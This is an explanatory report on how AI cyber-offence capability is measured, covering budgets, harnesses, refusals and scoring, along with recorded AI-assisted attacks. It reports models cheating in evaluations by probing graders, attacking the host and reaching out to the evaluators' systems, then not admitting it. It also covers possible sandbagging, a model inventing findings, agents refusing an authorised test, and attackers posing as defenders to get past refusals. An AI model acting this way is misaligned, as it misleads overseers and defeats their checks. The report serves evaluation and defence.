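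The volunteers also aren't criminals. A Meta employee giving up an afternoon has little reason to persist after an hour of failure, while an extortionist might keep going for a month. Criminals can also buy stolen passwords or ready-made tools, so a model's help with those steps could be less useful to them than to a volunteer. Researchers can pay volunteers for results to keep them trying, but they can't recruit the criminals they most want to know about.

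### Whether to keep running trials when models can attack alone

If a model can complete an attack from a one-line instruction, testing how much it helps novices with the same attack may seem pointless. The autonomous run already shows that a novice who can start the model can complete the attack, and it takes hours rather than the months a trial needs. Waiting for a trial could also be harmful if a developer treated the lack of a significant result as permission to release the model.

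But a model that can complete one attack alone can't necessarily complete every attack alone. The agent that Yu and colleagues tested failed to get inside the network, while most of the people using it succeeded, so an autonomous test would have underestimated the threat. Stronger models may also benefit from human help on harder targets. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), people who tried Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber-capable models in real-world environments found that the models may still need significant human expertise to work well. If so, skilled attackers could gain the most from such models, but most thresholds leave them out and RAND's trial didn't cover them.

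A trial can also test a model with its public safeguards on to see whether ordinary people get past the refusals or give up, which an autonomous run with the safeguards off can't show.

Developers could reasonably stop running trials on tasks that a model already completes reliably by itself and spend the money on targets where it still fails. These could include networks with active defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues say future evaluations are likely to need. Such trials should also include runs of the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and AI models working alone. In cybersecurity, the same design would show whether a novice improves or worsens the model's results. Adding experts who use the model would show whether their skill still makes a difference.

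## How budgets, tools and scoring errors change the result

Even when a model works alone, the testers decide how long it may keep trying, what software it runs in, and what counts as a success, so two teams can give the same model the same tasks and get very different scores. The usual choices keep the score below what a determined attacker could get from the model, while scoring errors can raise or lower it.

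### Token budgets

A token is a short piece of text, often a single word. A model on a long task rereads much of its earlier work at every turn, so it can use millions of tokens on one task. Testers cap the token budget to save money and keep results comparable. For a long time these caps had little effect on accuracy, because most models got stuck early and extra tokens rarely helped.

That changed with the models of late 2025, which made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private tasks with much higher limits, 50 million tokens for AISI and 1,000 turns for Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

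AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is a little over four doublings. If each doubling added three points, the success rate would rise by about 13 points, and raising it another 13 would take a budget of a billion tokens.

A low token cap is a poor stand-in for an attacker with little money, because these runs are cheap. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at one of its ranges cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got much less far. Testers face larger bills than attackers because they have to repeat many tasks many times.

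Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When the token cap is very low, cost per success is high because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the cap rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. A criminal seeking value for money would stop near the cap with the lowest cost per success. A state agency attacking one important target might keep spending well past that point, so the right cap depends on which attacker the test is meant to simulate.

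In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers checked whether results had levelled off at the token limit. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, three of five were still improving at 100 million. But the paper counts a model as still improving if it gains as little as about 0.3 percentage points between half the limit and the full limit, so the limit may have lowered some models' scores only slightly.

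The two models that levelled off on The Last Ones did so for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps on average, so its remaining failures probably had little to do with tokens, although a better harness or a hint from a person might still have helped. The earlier version was still making progress at 100 million tokens when the AI Security Institute tested it in April.

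### How a cap changes the apparent speed of progress

The longer a task would take a person, the more tokens a model needs. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, compared human time with token use across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and would need billions for a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

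A fixed cap therefore cuts models off on the longest tasks first, and among hacking puzzles these are largely the ones where newer models have an advantage. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts a puzzle as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. Newer models had more puzzles within reach than older ones, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens. The gains in reach and consistency were largest on the hard puzzles.

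Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% time horizon from about two hours to about 14, according to AISI. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the higher figure is an extrapolation and could be far off. One recent model had a smaller increase, from around 40 minutes to around four hours, which is within the range of the tasks.

AISI also found that, for models released over the previous year, the trend in progress looked about 60% steeper at the higher token limit. That would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap and a simple harness so that it can compare new models with old ones. This is reasonable, but the underestimate grows as models get better at using tokens, so a capped trend will tend to show progress as slower than it is.

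### The software around the model

Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, tested how much the harness matters in an attack. The firm first set 18 American and Chinese models against a company-style network. Each model could run commands on an attacking machine but had no other help from a harness. Half of each model's score was for how far it got into the network, and half was for finding flaws in compiled software.

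In Booz Allen's AI threat ranking, Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80, Grok-4.5 scored 49, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Booz Allen then gave Sonnet an attack harness and reports that it "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* says the software closed a 67-point gap.

That figure is probably too high. Sonnet had scored zero for finding flaws, so even a perfect intrusion score would have raised its total only to 50. The harness result seems to be about the intrusion half, where Sonnet had scored 27 and Mythos 86. Closing that 59-point gap would still make the original ranking almost useless for predicting what an attacker could do with Sonnet.

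This result warrants caution because "rivaled" is much vaguer than a score, and Booz Allen seems to have compared Sonnet in a harness with Mythos without one. Mythos might have outperformed Sonnet again with the same software. The firm also released the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, as The Next Web points out, so it benefits commercially from a finding that cheap software makes ordinary models dangerous.

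Other studies also find that the harness matters, though their results are less dramatic. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), which reviews earlier benchmarks, concludes that adding a harness makes more difference than moving to the next generation of model. Much of that difference comes from letting the model run commands rather than only write answers, and a serious attacker would let it run commands anyway. Outside cybersecurity, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared several harnesses on general assistant tasks. Changing only the harness shifted one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness, contrary to Starace's prediction that better models would depend less on the harness.

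Improvements in harnesses can also look like improvements in models. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, success on the company's hardest puzzles was near zero until mid-2025, then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to changes in both the models and the harnesses. Anyone who uses it to forecast the next generation of models is assuming that harnesses will keep improving too.

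The model still matters. When AISI compared models in the same type of harness, newer ones made better use of large budgets. But a harness costs much less to build than a model, and people keep improving harnesses after a model's release, so a score from before release can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. This is a particular problem for models that anyone can download, since the developer can't withdraw them. AISI says its tests probably understate slightly what such models can do, because it didn't tune the set-up for them.

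### Refusals

If a model refuses a fifth of its tasks and solves half of the rest, it scores 40%. A reader who sees only that score can't tell that the model solved 50% of the tasks it attempted.

Testers working with a developer can usually have its filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute disables "some safety filters" during testing. Filters are programs, separate from the model, that block requests or answers. The model may also refuse because of its training, so a result labelled "safeguards off" may still include some refusals, and the score may not be the model's best.

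Outsiders often lack such an arrangement. By 28 October 2026, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded its index to 30 models, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks because the firm lacked specially authorised accounts. The index marks such models with an asterisk because their positions partly reflect what Booz Allen had permission to do. Models that refused attacks could still look for flaws in software, the other half of the test, so their refusals are little guide to how well they did there.

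Refusals also depend on which version of a model a tester has. In Booz Allen's original tests, OpenAI's general model refused a task that required it to avoid detection, but a version tuned for cybersecurity carried it out. OpenAI offers a similar version to vetted defenders, many of whom had faced high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A test of the general version would underestimate what someone with access to the tuned version could do.

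Refusals have a small effect in some tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's puzzles, mostly those involving reverse engineering, and AISI got past the refusals by retrying the same tasks. A tester who allowed only one attempt and didn't check why it failed would have recorded a weakness in reverse engineering.

### Recognising a test and failing on purpose

Most cyber tests are not designed to look very real. A prompt that asks for a flag makes it obvious that the task is a puzzle, and some models act on that. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes models probing the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer, which makes sense only if the models took the task to be a test.

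A capability score can still be accurate if the model recognises that it is being tested. Recognising the test could raise the score of a model with its safeguards on, because the model may help with a puzzle but refuse to attack a real company. It would lower the score if the model deliberately underperformed.

A model's ability to recognize a test is a bigger problem for tests of propensity, which measure what the model tends to do. In the AI Security Institute's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, the model recognized that it was completing a cyber evaluation. Recognizing a test may lead a model to take risks it would avoid on a live network, or to behave better than it would when unobserved. The test can't show which effect is more common.

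The AI Security Institute and OpenAI have both shown that models can fail a test on purpose, but neither found signs that models usually do this without being told to.

AISI found that newer models did worse than the ones before them on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. This would happen if newer models refused more often, or if their training had improved some skills at the expense of others, so the pattern is not necessarily suspicious. With only a few attempts per task, chance alone would also produce some reversals.

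Models' frequent cheating is some evidence that they don't often fail on purpose, because a model that breaks the rules to capture a flag is evidently trying to pass. But a model could still try hard on most tasks and hold back on the few that would trigger stronger safeguards. Its written reasoning might not reveal this, since models in AISI's study often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and could presumably leave out a decision to fail as well.

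### What a handful of runs can show

Claude Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones was three complete runs out of ten, or 30%. Ten runs are too few to estimate the true success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and any rate in between fits the result reasonably well. At a true rate of 7%, a model would complete three or more of ten runs only about one time in 40, and at 65% it would complete three or fewer about as rarely.

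The difference matters to someone who can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker who succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, compared with about 50% for one who succeeds on 7%. The table applies the same calculation to three results from AISI's ranges.

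| Result | True rates that fit (95% interval) | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts, at the lowest of these rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | About 50% |
| Newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | About 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which is a big assumption outside a laboratory. Suppose a model can always break into 30% of companies and never into the rest. Its average success rate is 30%, but ten attempts against one randomly chosen company would still give it only a 30% chance of getting in. Mythos Preview succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on the same network, so retrying clearly helps there. It may not help against a company whose defences the model can't get past, and a real company may notice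 the first attempt and block the second.

Small samples also make it hard to compare models. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished twice as many runs as the earlier one, but if the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did, and this is better evidence that it was stronger. A tester would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of telling a true completion rate of 30% from one of 60%. Those 84 runs would cost around $7,000 at $85 each, which a government institute could afford, but someone would also have to check 84 long transcripts.

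A model that fails every attempt may still have a success rate above zero. If its success rate is p, it fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest plausible success rate, which is approximately 3/n, so 30 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 10%. The approximation slightly overestimates this limit for very small samples. After five failures, it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%. AISI usually allows five attempts per puzzle, so a model might be able to solve a puzzle nearly half the time even if it never did so in testing. Averaging over many puzzles makes the overall score much more reliable, but not the result for any single puzzle.

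AISI acknowledges that its budget studies had too few runs to estimate true success rates precisely, but enough to show that larger budgets help. Data can therefore be good evidence of a trend even when they are too imprecise to show reliably whether a model has passed a particular threshold.

### Cheating and unintended solutions

AISI defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its scope, to take an unintended shortcut. Every model it checked in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time, without being prompted to. Common methods included searching the internet for the solution and attacking machines other than the target, such as the one the model was running on.

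The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sol could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats. It thinks the way a company trains its models matters more.

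These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't show how much cheating inflates scores. Even if all 67 of GPT-5.4's attempts had worked and nobody had noticed, its score would have been at most about 14 percentage points too high. The real effect should be much smaller, because AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. It knows of no cheat that got through, though some may have gone undetected. An AI monitor counted the attempts for the study, and AISI treats the rates as minimums because the monitor may also miss cases.

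Not every tester has been able to clean up its results. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AISI.

Counting a cheating run as a failure can also make a score too low, because the model might have solved the task properly if it hadn't found the shortcut. Some cheating is real hacking. A model that breaks into the evaluation software has attacked a real system that the testers were trying to protect. This is arguably more worrying than solving the task, even though it doesn't show the skill that the task was testing.

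A model can solve a task in an unintended way without breaking any rules. GPT-5.5 captured many of its ExploitGym flags through flaws other than the intended ones. Testers can publish one score that includes such solutions, to show whether a model can break into a program at all, and another that excludes them, to show whether it can exploit a particular flaw.

### Broken tasks and faulty marking

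Cyber tests are complicated software, and sometimes they don't work. AISI once gave a model a task that a set-up mistake had made impossible. The model kept looking for a way to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Impossible tasks also lower scores. In a suite of 71 tasks, four impossible ones would limit every model to 94%, and a reader might assume the missing 6% were the hardest hacking tasks.

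Mistakes can also make a test too easy, as the router error in Zero Energy did. A mistake that lowers scores may be harder to spot, because testers expect models to fail at hard tasks and have less reason to investigate a failure than a surprising success.

Testers also have to decide how to count runs that fail for technical reasons. GPT-6 Astra's record on Zero Energy was 11 of 11 because AISI left out a run that a technical fault had ended early. Counting that run as a failure would have given 11 of 12, or 92%. Leaving it out was reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model. But if testers checked only failed runs for technical faults, they would exclude too many failures and overstate the success rate. It is safer to set the rule for excluding runs before seeing any results.

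Reported scores can also be unclear. Booz Allen reports that all nine frontier models it tested on a real, previously unseen flaw scored zero, but in the same paragraph it says that Anthropic's frontier models identified the flaw and that Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web noticed the contradiction and suggests that the zero reflects how the test was scored, not what happened in every attempt. If so, the score leaves out the test's most important result, that one model could exploit the flaw.

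### What transcripts add to a pass rate

A transcript records everything a model wrote and did during a run, along with the computer's output. Reading it is often the only way to find out why a run failed. Of two models that score zero, one that was still making progress when its tokens ran out would probably do better with a bigger budget, while one that had been repeating the same failed command for hours probably wouldn't.

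In Booz Allen's test with the real flaw, one leading model examined the right part of the program and analysed it correctly, but then decided it was safe. In a pass rate, this counts the same as never having looked there. The two are very different for an attacker, because someone who knew a little about the software could have told the model to look again.

Transcripts can also show which kind of help a model needs. In late 2025, Irregular found that models were good at the details of an attack, such as writing correct commands and reading logs, but poor at strategy. They lost track of the network, or couldn't think of a new approach when one failed. A better harness can help a model remember a network, and a skilled person can supply a strategy. So these failures were weaker evidence of safety than failures to write a working exploit would have been. The newest models are much better at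 long attacks, as the Zero Energy results show.

Successful runs also need checking. A transcript can show whether the model worked out the solution, remembered a published one, or found a mistake in the test. It can also show how much of the model's activity defenders could have detected, which matters when predicting how the attack would go against a company with a security team.

Models don't always write down their reasoning, which limits what testers can learn from it. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any for the specific action that counted as cheating. In other cases, AISI saw a model consider whether something would be cheating and then do it anyway. When asked afterwards, models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

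There are also hundreds of transcripts, and they are very long. AISI uses an AI monitor to help read them, but had to revise it several times because it kept flagging innocent behaviour. AISI worries that as companies release models faster, outside testers will face pressure to publish before they have finished checking.

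## Authorised tests on real systems, and recorded attacks

A test score helps predict what a model can do in a real attack only if models that score well also do well against systems that weren't built as tests. Evidence on this ranges from laboratory attacks on real products to actual crimes. The closer the evidence comes to a real attack, the harder it is to interpret, mainly because criminals, unlike laboratories, don't report their failures.

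### Real products in a laboratory

According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of real phones, databases and other products, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 15% | 38% |

These scores are far below the same models' results on Irregular's short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, where Sol averaged 85% and Astra 100%. The short tasks also understated Astra's lead, since it solved two and a half times as many real-product challenges as Sol. Irregular's long attack scenarios were a better predictor. Sol scored 27% and Astra 59% on those, which is still higher than on real products, but the ratio between the two models is about the same. Not all the suites count success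 the same way, so the exact gaps mean little, but Sol's drop from 85% to 15% is too large for scoring differences to explain.

The difficulty levels are Irregular's predictions, because the challenges contain no planted flaws and nobody knows how hard one is until someone solves it. Irregular bases them on factors such as how closely researchers have already examined the code, how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine, and how strong the protections are. The predictions were poor for these two models. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones. Astra's 39% on Hard challenges is therefore weak evidence that it can do what human experts find hard. Irregular accepts that a single prediction can be wrong and recommends judging a model on the whole suite.

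Sol's score of zero at Elite level is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol solved at most about 17% at any lower level and 15% overall, so Elite challenges make up at most about a seventh of the suite, or roughly 30 challenges. A model with a 10% chance of solving each one would still fail all 30 about one time in 24.

The successes also differ in how useful they would be to an attacker. Astra found a previously unknown flaw in the latest release of a widely used database that would let anyone who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. It also ran its own code in a browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape it. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a flaw that let an app allowed only to read text messages change or delete them, which is much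 less serious than taking over the phone. Some of the 226 challenges use old software with publicly known flaws, so the total of 86 includes both finding flaws and exploiting known ones.

### Searching government code

Defenders can look for flaws in working systems by reading the code, without attacking anyone. In weekly hackathons, British government teams used AI models to examine code that departments had published. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that a month's work produced 407 findings across nine organisations and cost £13,000 in tokens.

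That is about £32 per finding, excluding staff costs. In one team, a person checked every line of the results by hand to remove false alarms. The 407 findings vary widely in importance. One critical flaw would have let an outsider run code in the automated system that supports a key digital service. Other findings were problems that staff already knew about and had protected against in other ways. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

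The models found serious flaws in code that had already passed extensive checks before publication. But nobody knows how many flaws they missed, so there is no success rate to compare with a benchmark score. The organisers warn that a model with a high benchmark score won't necessarily find real flaws.

The organisers also concluded that many leading and near-leading models scan code about equally well if the software around them is good. Benchmarks such as ExploitBench show much larger gaps, but they test whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been given, not whether it can find one. An attacker who only needs to find an overlooked mistake in public code may not need the best model. A developer that judged its model safe because it trailed the leader on exploit benchmarks could therefore underestimate this risk.

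### AI agents and professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten professional testers attack a large university's computer science networks, with the university's permission. The networks were in use at the time and contain about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and up to ten hours of working time. The AI agents had the same starting point. Each confirmed flaw earned points based on its technical difficulty and the harm it could do.

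The researchers also built their own harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate component checks findings before submitting them. They ran two versions, each of which submitted 11 findings. The version that combined several companies' models had nine valid findings and scored 95.2 points, placing second overall behind a professional who scored 111.4. The version that used only GPT-5 had six valid findings and scored 53.2, beating five of the ten professionals, one of them by 0.2 points.

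Existing harnesses did much worse than ARTEMIS. GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex beat only two of the professionals. Claude Code and another agent refused the task, although the same models did not refuse when they ran inside ARTEMIS. Testing only Claude Code would have produced zero findings for a model that did most of the work in the second-place entry, which used a different harness.

Lin and colleagues also give scores on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, for some of the same combinations of model and harness.

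| Harness and model | Cybench | Points on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

The two GPT-5 scores on Cybench fit 18 and 17 successes out of 37 tasks, but on the live network ARTEMIS scored almost three times as many points as CyAgent, a simpler harness. The Cybench scores did not predict this gap. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS adds no knowledge of hacking but helps a model plan and keep track of its work, which matters little on a puzzle with one machine. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than GPT-5 on Cybench but slightly better on the network, though each combination of model and harness had only one live run, so the small difference there could be chance.

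It is harder to say whether the agents did better or worse than their puzzle scores suggested. GPT-5 solved fewer than half of the Cybench puzzles, but in a good harness it performed about as well as the middle of a group of professionals. Anyone who took its puzzle score to mean it was half as good as an expert would have underestimated it. But nobody tested these professionals on Cybench, so there is no common scale. A live network can also be easier than a puzzle, because an agent with 8,000 machines to choose from can score well by finding a few weak ones, whereas a puzzle requires it to exploit one particular weakness.

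The study's abstract compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about as much as the professional. An agent can still work through the night, and model prices tend to fall.

Agents and people missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave control of a Windows machine through its remote-access page. ARTEMIS missed it because it was bad at using graphical interfaces, and reported minor problems with the same page instead. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an older server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not open it. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. As on AgentCyberRange, much of the difficulty was knowing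 where to look.

The test was less realistic in its defence, because the university's IT staff knew about it and manually approved suspicious actions that the defences would otherwise have blocked. This probably made the scores too high for both people and agents. The ten-hour limit had the opposite effect, since a professional test usually lasts one or two weeks. A researcher watched every agent in real time, ready to stop it, and no agent went outside the permitted machines.

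Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws provide another kind of permitted test. Irregular notes that XBOW, which is building an automated attacker for security testing, says its agent topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform for such rewards. This shows that an agent can find many flaws that the owners of live systems want to know about. But the ranking doesn't show how many systems the agent tried without success, or how much of the checking people did.

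Better scoring could make tests on complex targets easier to compare. Conde and Mendes (2026) argue in *From Controlled to the Wild* that existing benchmarks give limited guidance about which agents will do best on real targets, because they reward reaching a goal the testers chose. They propose counting the confirmed flaws an agent finds. Experts maintain a list of a target's known flaws, a language model matches the agent's reports against it, and the experts update the list when an agent finds something new. Each agent runs several times. Repeated runs of ARTEMIS would show whether its second place was typical or lucky.

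### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-documented early case of an AI model carrying out most of a real attack dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

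The group had built a harness that divided each attack into small jobs for separate copies of Claude. The operators pretended to be security firms doing defensive tests, and each job looked harmless by itself. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, from studying the targets to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, whether to use stolen login details, and what data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

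If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, and in a real attack a false claim of success can waste hours of an operator's time. Capture-the-flag tests hardly measure this extra work, because the marking software instantly rejects a false flag and the model can carry on.

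Anthropic doesn't say which versions of Claude the group used, so the comparison has to use models of about the same age. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 38% of Cybench. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released shortly after detecting the campaign, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on the AI Security Institute's tasks. In *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, Irregular reported that no model it had tested could solve any of its long scenarios. Irregular wrote this after the campaign became public, so it wasn't a prediction, but it shows how models of that period would have done on a test of a whole attack.

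Claude did better in the field than those scenarios suggested. It couldn't finish one simulated operation, but it helped to break into real companies and government agencies. The human role can explain the difference. Irregular found that models of the time were good at individual steps and poor at strategy, and in GTG-1002 the operators supplied the strategy while the harness gave Claude individual steps to carry out. A time horizon of 16 minutes doesn't limit an attacker much if someone has already divided the attack into short tasks.

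RAND's uplift trial started in the same month and used models of the same generation, and almost none of its participants completed the harder attacks. The participants weren't expert hackers, whereas the people behind GTG-1002 were professionals with money and a purpose-built harness.

### Recorded attacks in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had found that every kind of attacker it investigated worked in the same way. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None of the cyber cases involved the more capable Mythos or Fable models, so Mythos Preview's high test scores are not direct evidence about these attacks.

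The largest thefts were by suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. After breaking into a software provider, they stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in around 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all the work. In another attack, the criminals went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

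Before these cases became public, Claude Opus 4.6 had completed an average of only half the steps on the range The Last Ones, and had never finished it. Nobody who saw that score would have predicted a theft from 200 companies with so little human effort. But the conditions were different. Most of the group's intrusions began with stolen login details, and an attacker who already has a valid token may need only a few steps to reach the data. The criminals could also tell Claude to keep trying, and move on to another company if it failed.

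A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations and continuously searched for unknown flaws in security products. One automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several flaws in its own laboratory, but models often report flaws that turn out to be useless. Most publicly available models did poorly on ExploitBench, but the products the group studied may have been much easier to exploit than a browser. The results can't be compared without knowing exactly which models the group used and how many of its findings were real.

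According to Anthropic, Russian spies used Claude agents to monitor whether security products detected their malicious software and, when one did, to change the software until it went undetected. This success isn't comparable with the results of Irregular's evasion tasks, where even the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded only about half the time. The spies were testing files against known products and could retry in private as often as they liked, whereas an intruder moving through a network may alert the victim with the first mistake. The spies' success doesn't show that models can do this undetected.

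Anthropic concludes from such cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its best example is a single French-speaking activist who used Claude to attack European political parties and media organisations. The activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, against at least four victims, and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform. But the activist had built a custom scanning tool, so was not a novice, and two of the GTG-10007 operators were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. Recorded attacks, unlike uplift trials, have no comparison group, so Anthropic can show that these attackers used Claude heavily but not what they would have achieved without it.

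In one case, a Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. The same person had attacked about 30 AI companies in four days by repeating one method that had worked before. Reports rarely describe failures in this much detail, and this one is known partly because the target was the company writing the report.

People still set the goals and reviewed the results in most of Anthropic's cases. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reported that Google had not yet observed an attack that ran from start to finish without human involvement. Google reported one in November 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that monitors security fixes for widely used software, then writes and launches attacks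 on the flaws without human direction. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

Mythos Preview had finished a simulated company attack without help in April, seven months earlier. That gap is at best a rough guide to how long criminals take to catch up with laboratory results. The simulated attack went deep into one network, while the French campaign used recently fixed flaws to attack many websites, which is probably easier to do. The attackers used both leading models and models running on their own machines, but the models are unnamed, so there are no earlier test scores to compare. Google may also have missed a fully automated attack before November.

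The same Google findings include evidence that attackers' tools are less reliable than a high score might suggest. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. The automated attacks also left obvious traces. Yet Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may have contributed to that rise, but a count of exploited flaws can't show who or what found them. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit it had found that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google says it may have stopped the attacker from using the exploit widely.

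Most attackers don't seem to need new flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that they exploited familiar weaknesses, such as passwords left in published code and systems that didn't require a login, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). But the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Pre-release tests increasingly concentrate on the hardest targets because the best models have mastered the easy ones. These tests help find the limit of a model's ability, but defenders can learn little from them about the threat from a cheap model that searches widely for easy weaknesses.

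### Attacks that never enter the record

In the same week, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency announced the country's first five confirmed attacks by AI agents. Four had succeeded, including two of the three against operators of critical infrastructure, though none caused major disruption. The 80% success rate may overstate how often such attacks succeed, because organisations reported the cases voluntarily. A company that blocks an attack has less reason to report it, and may never learn that an AI agent was behind it.

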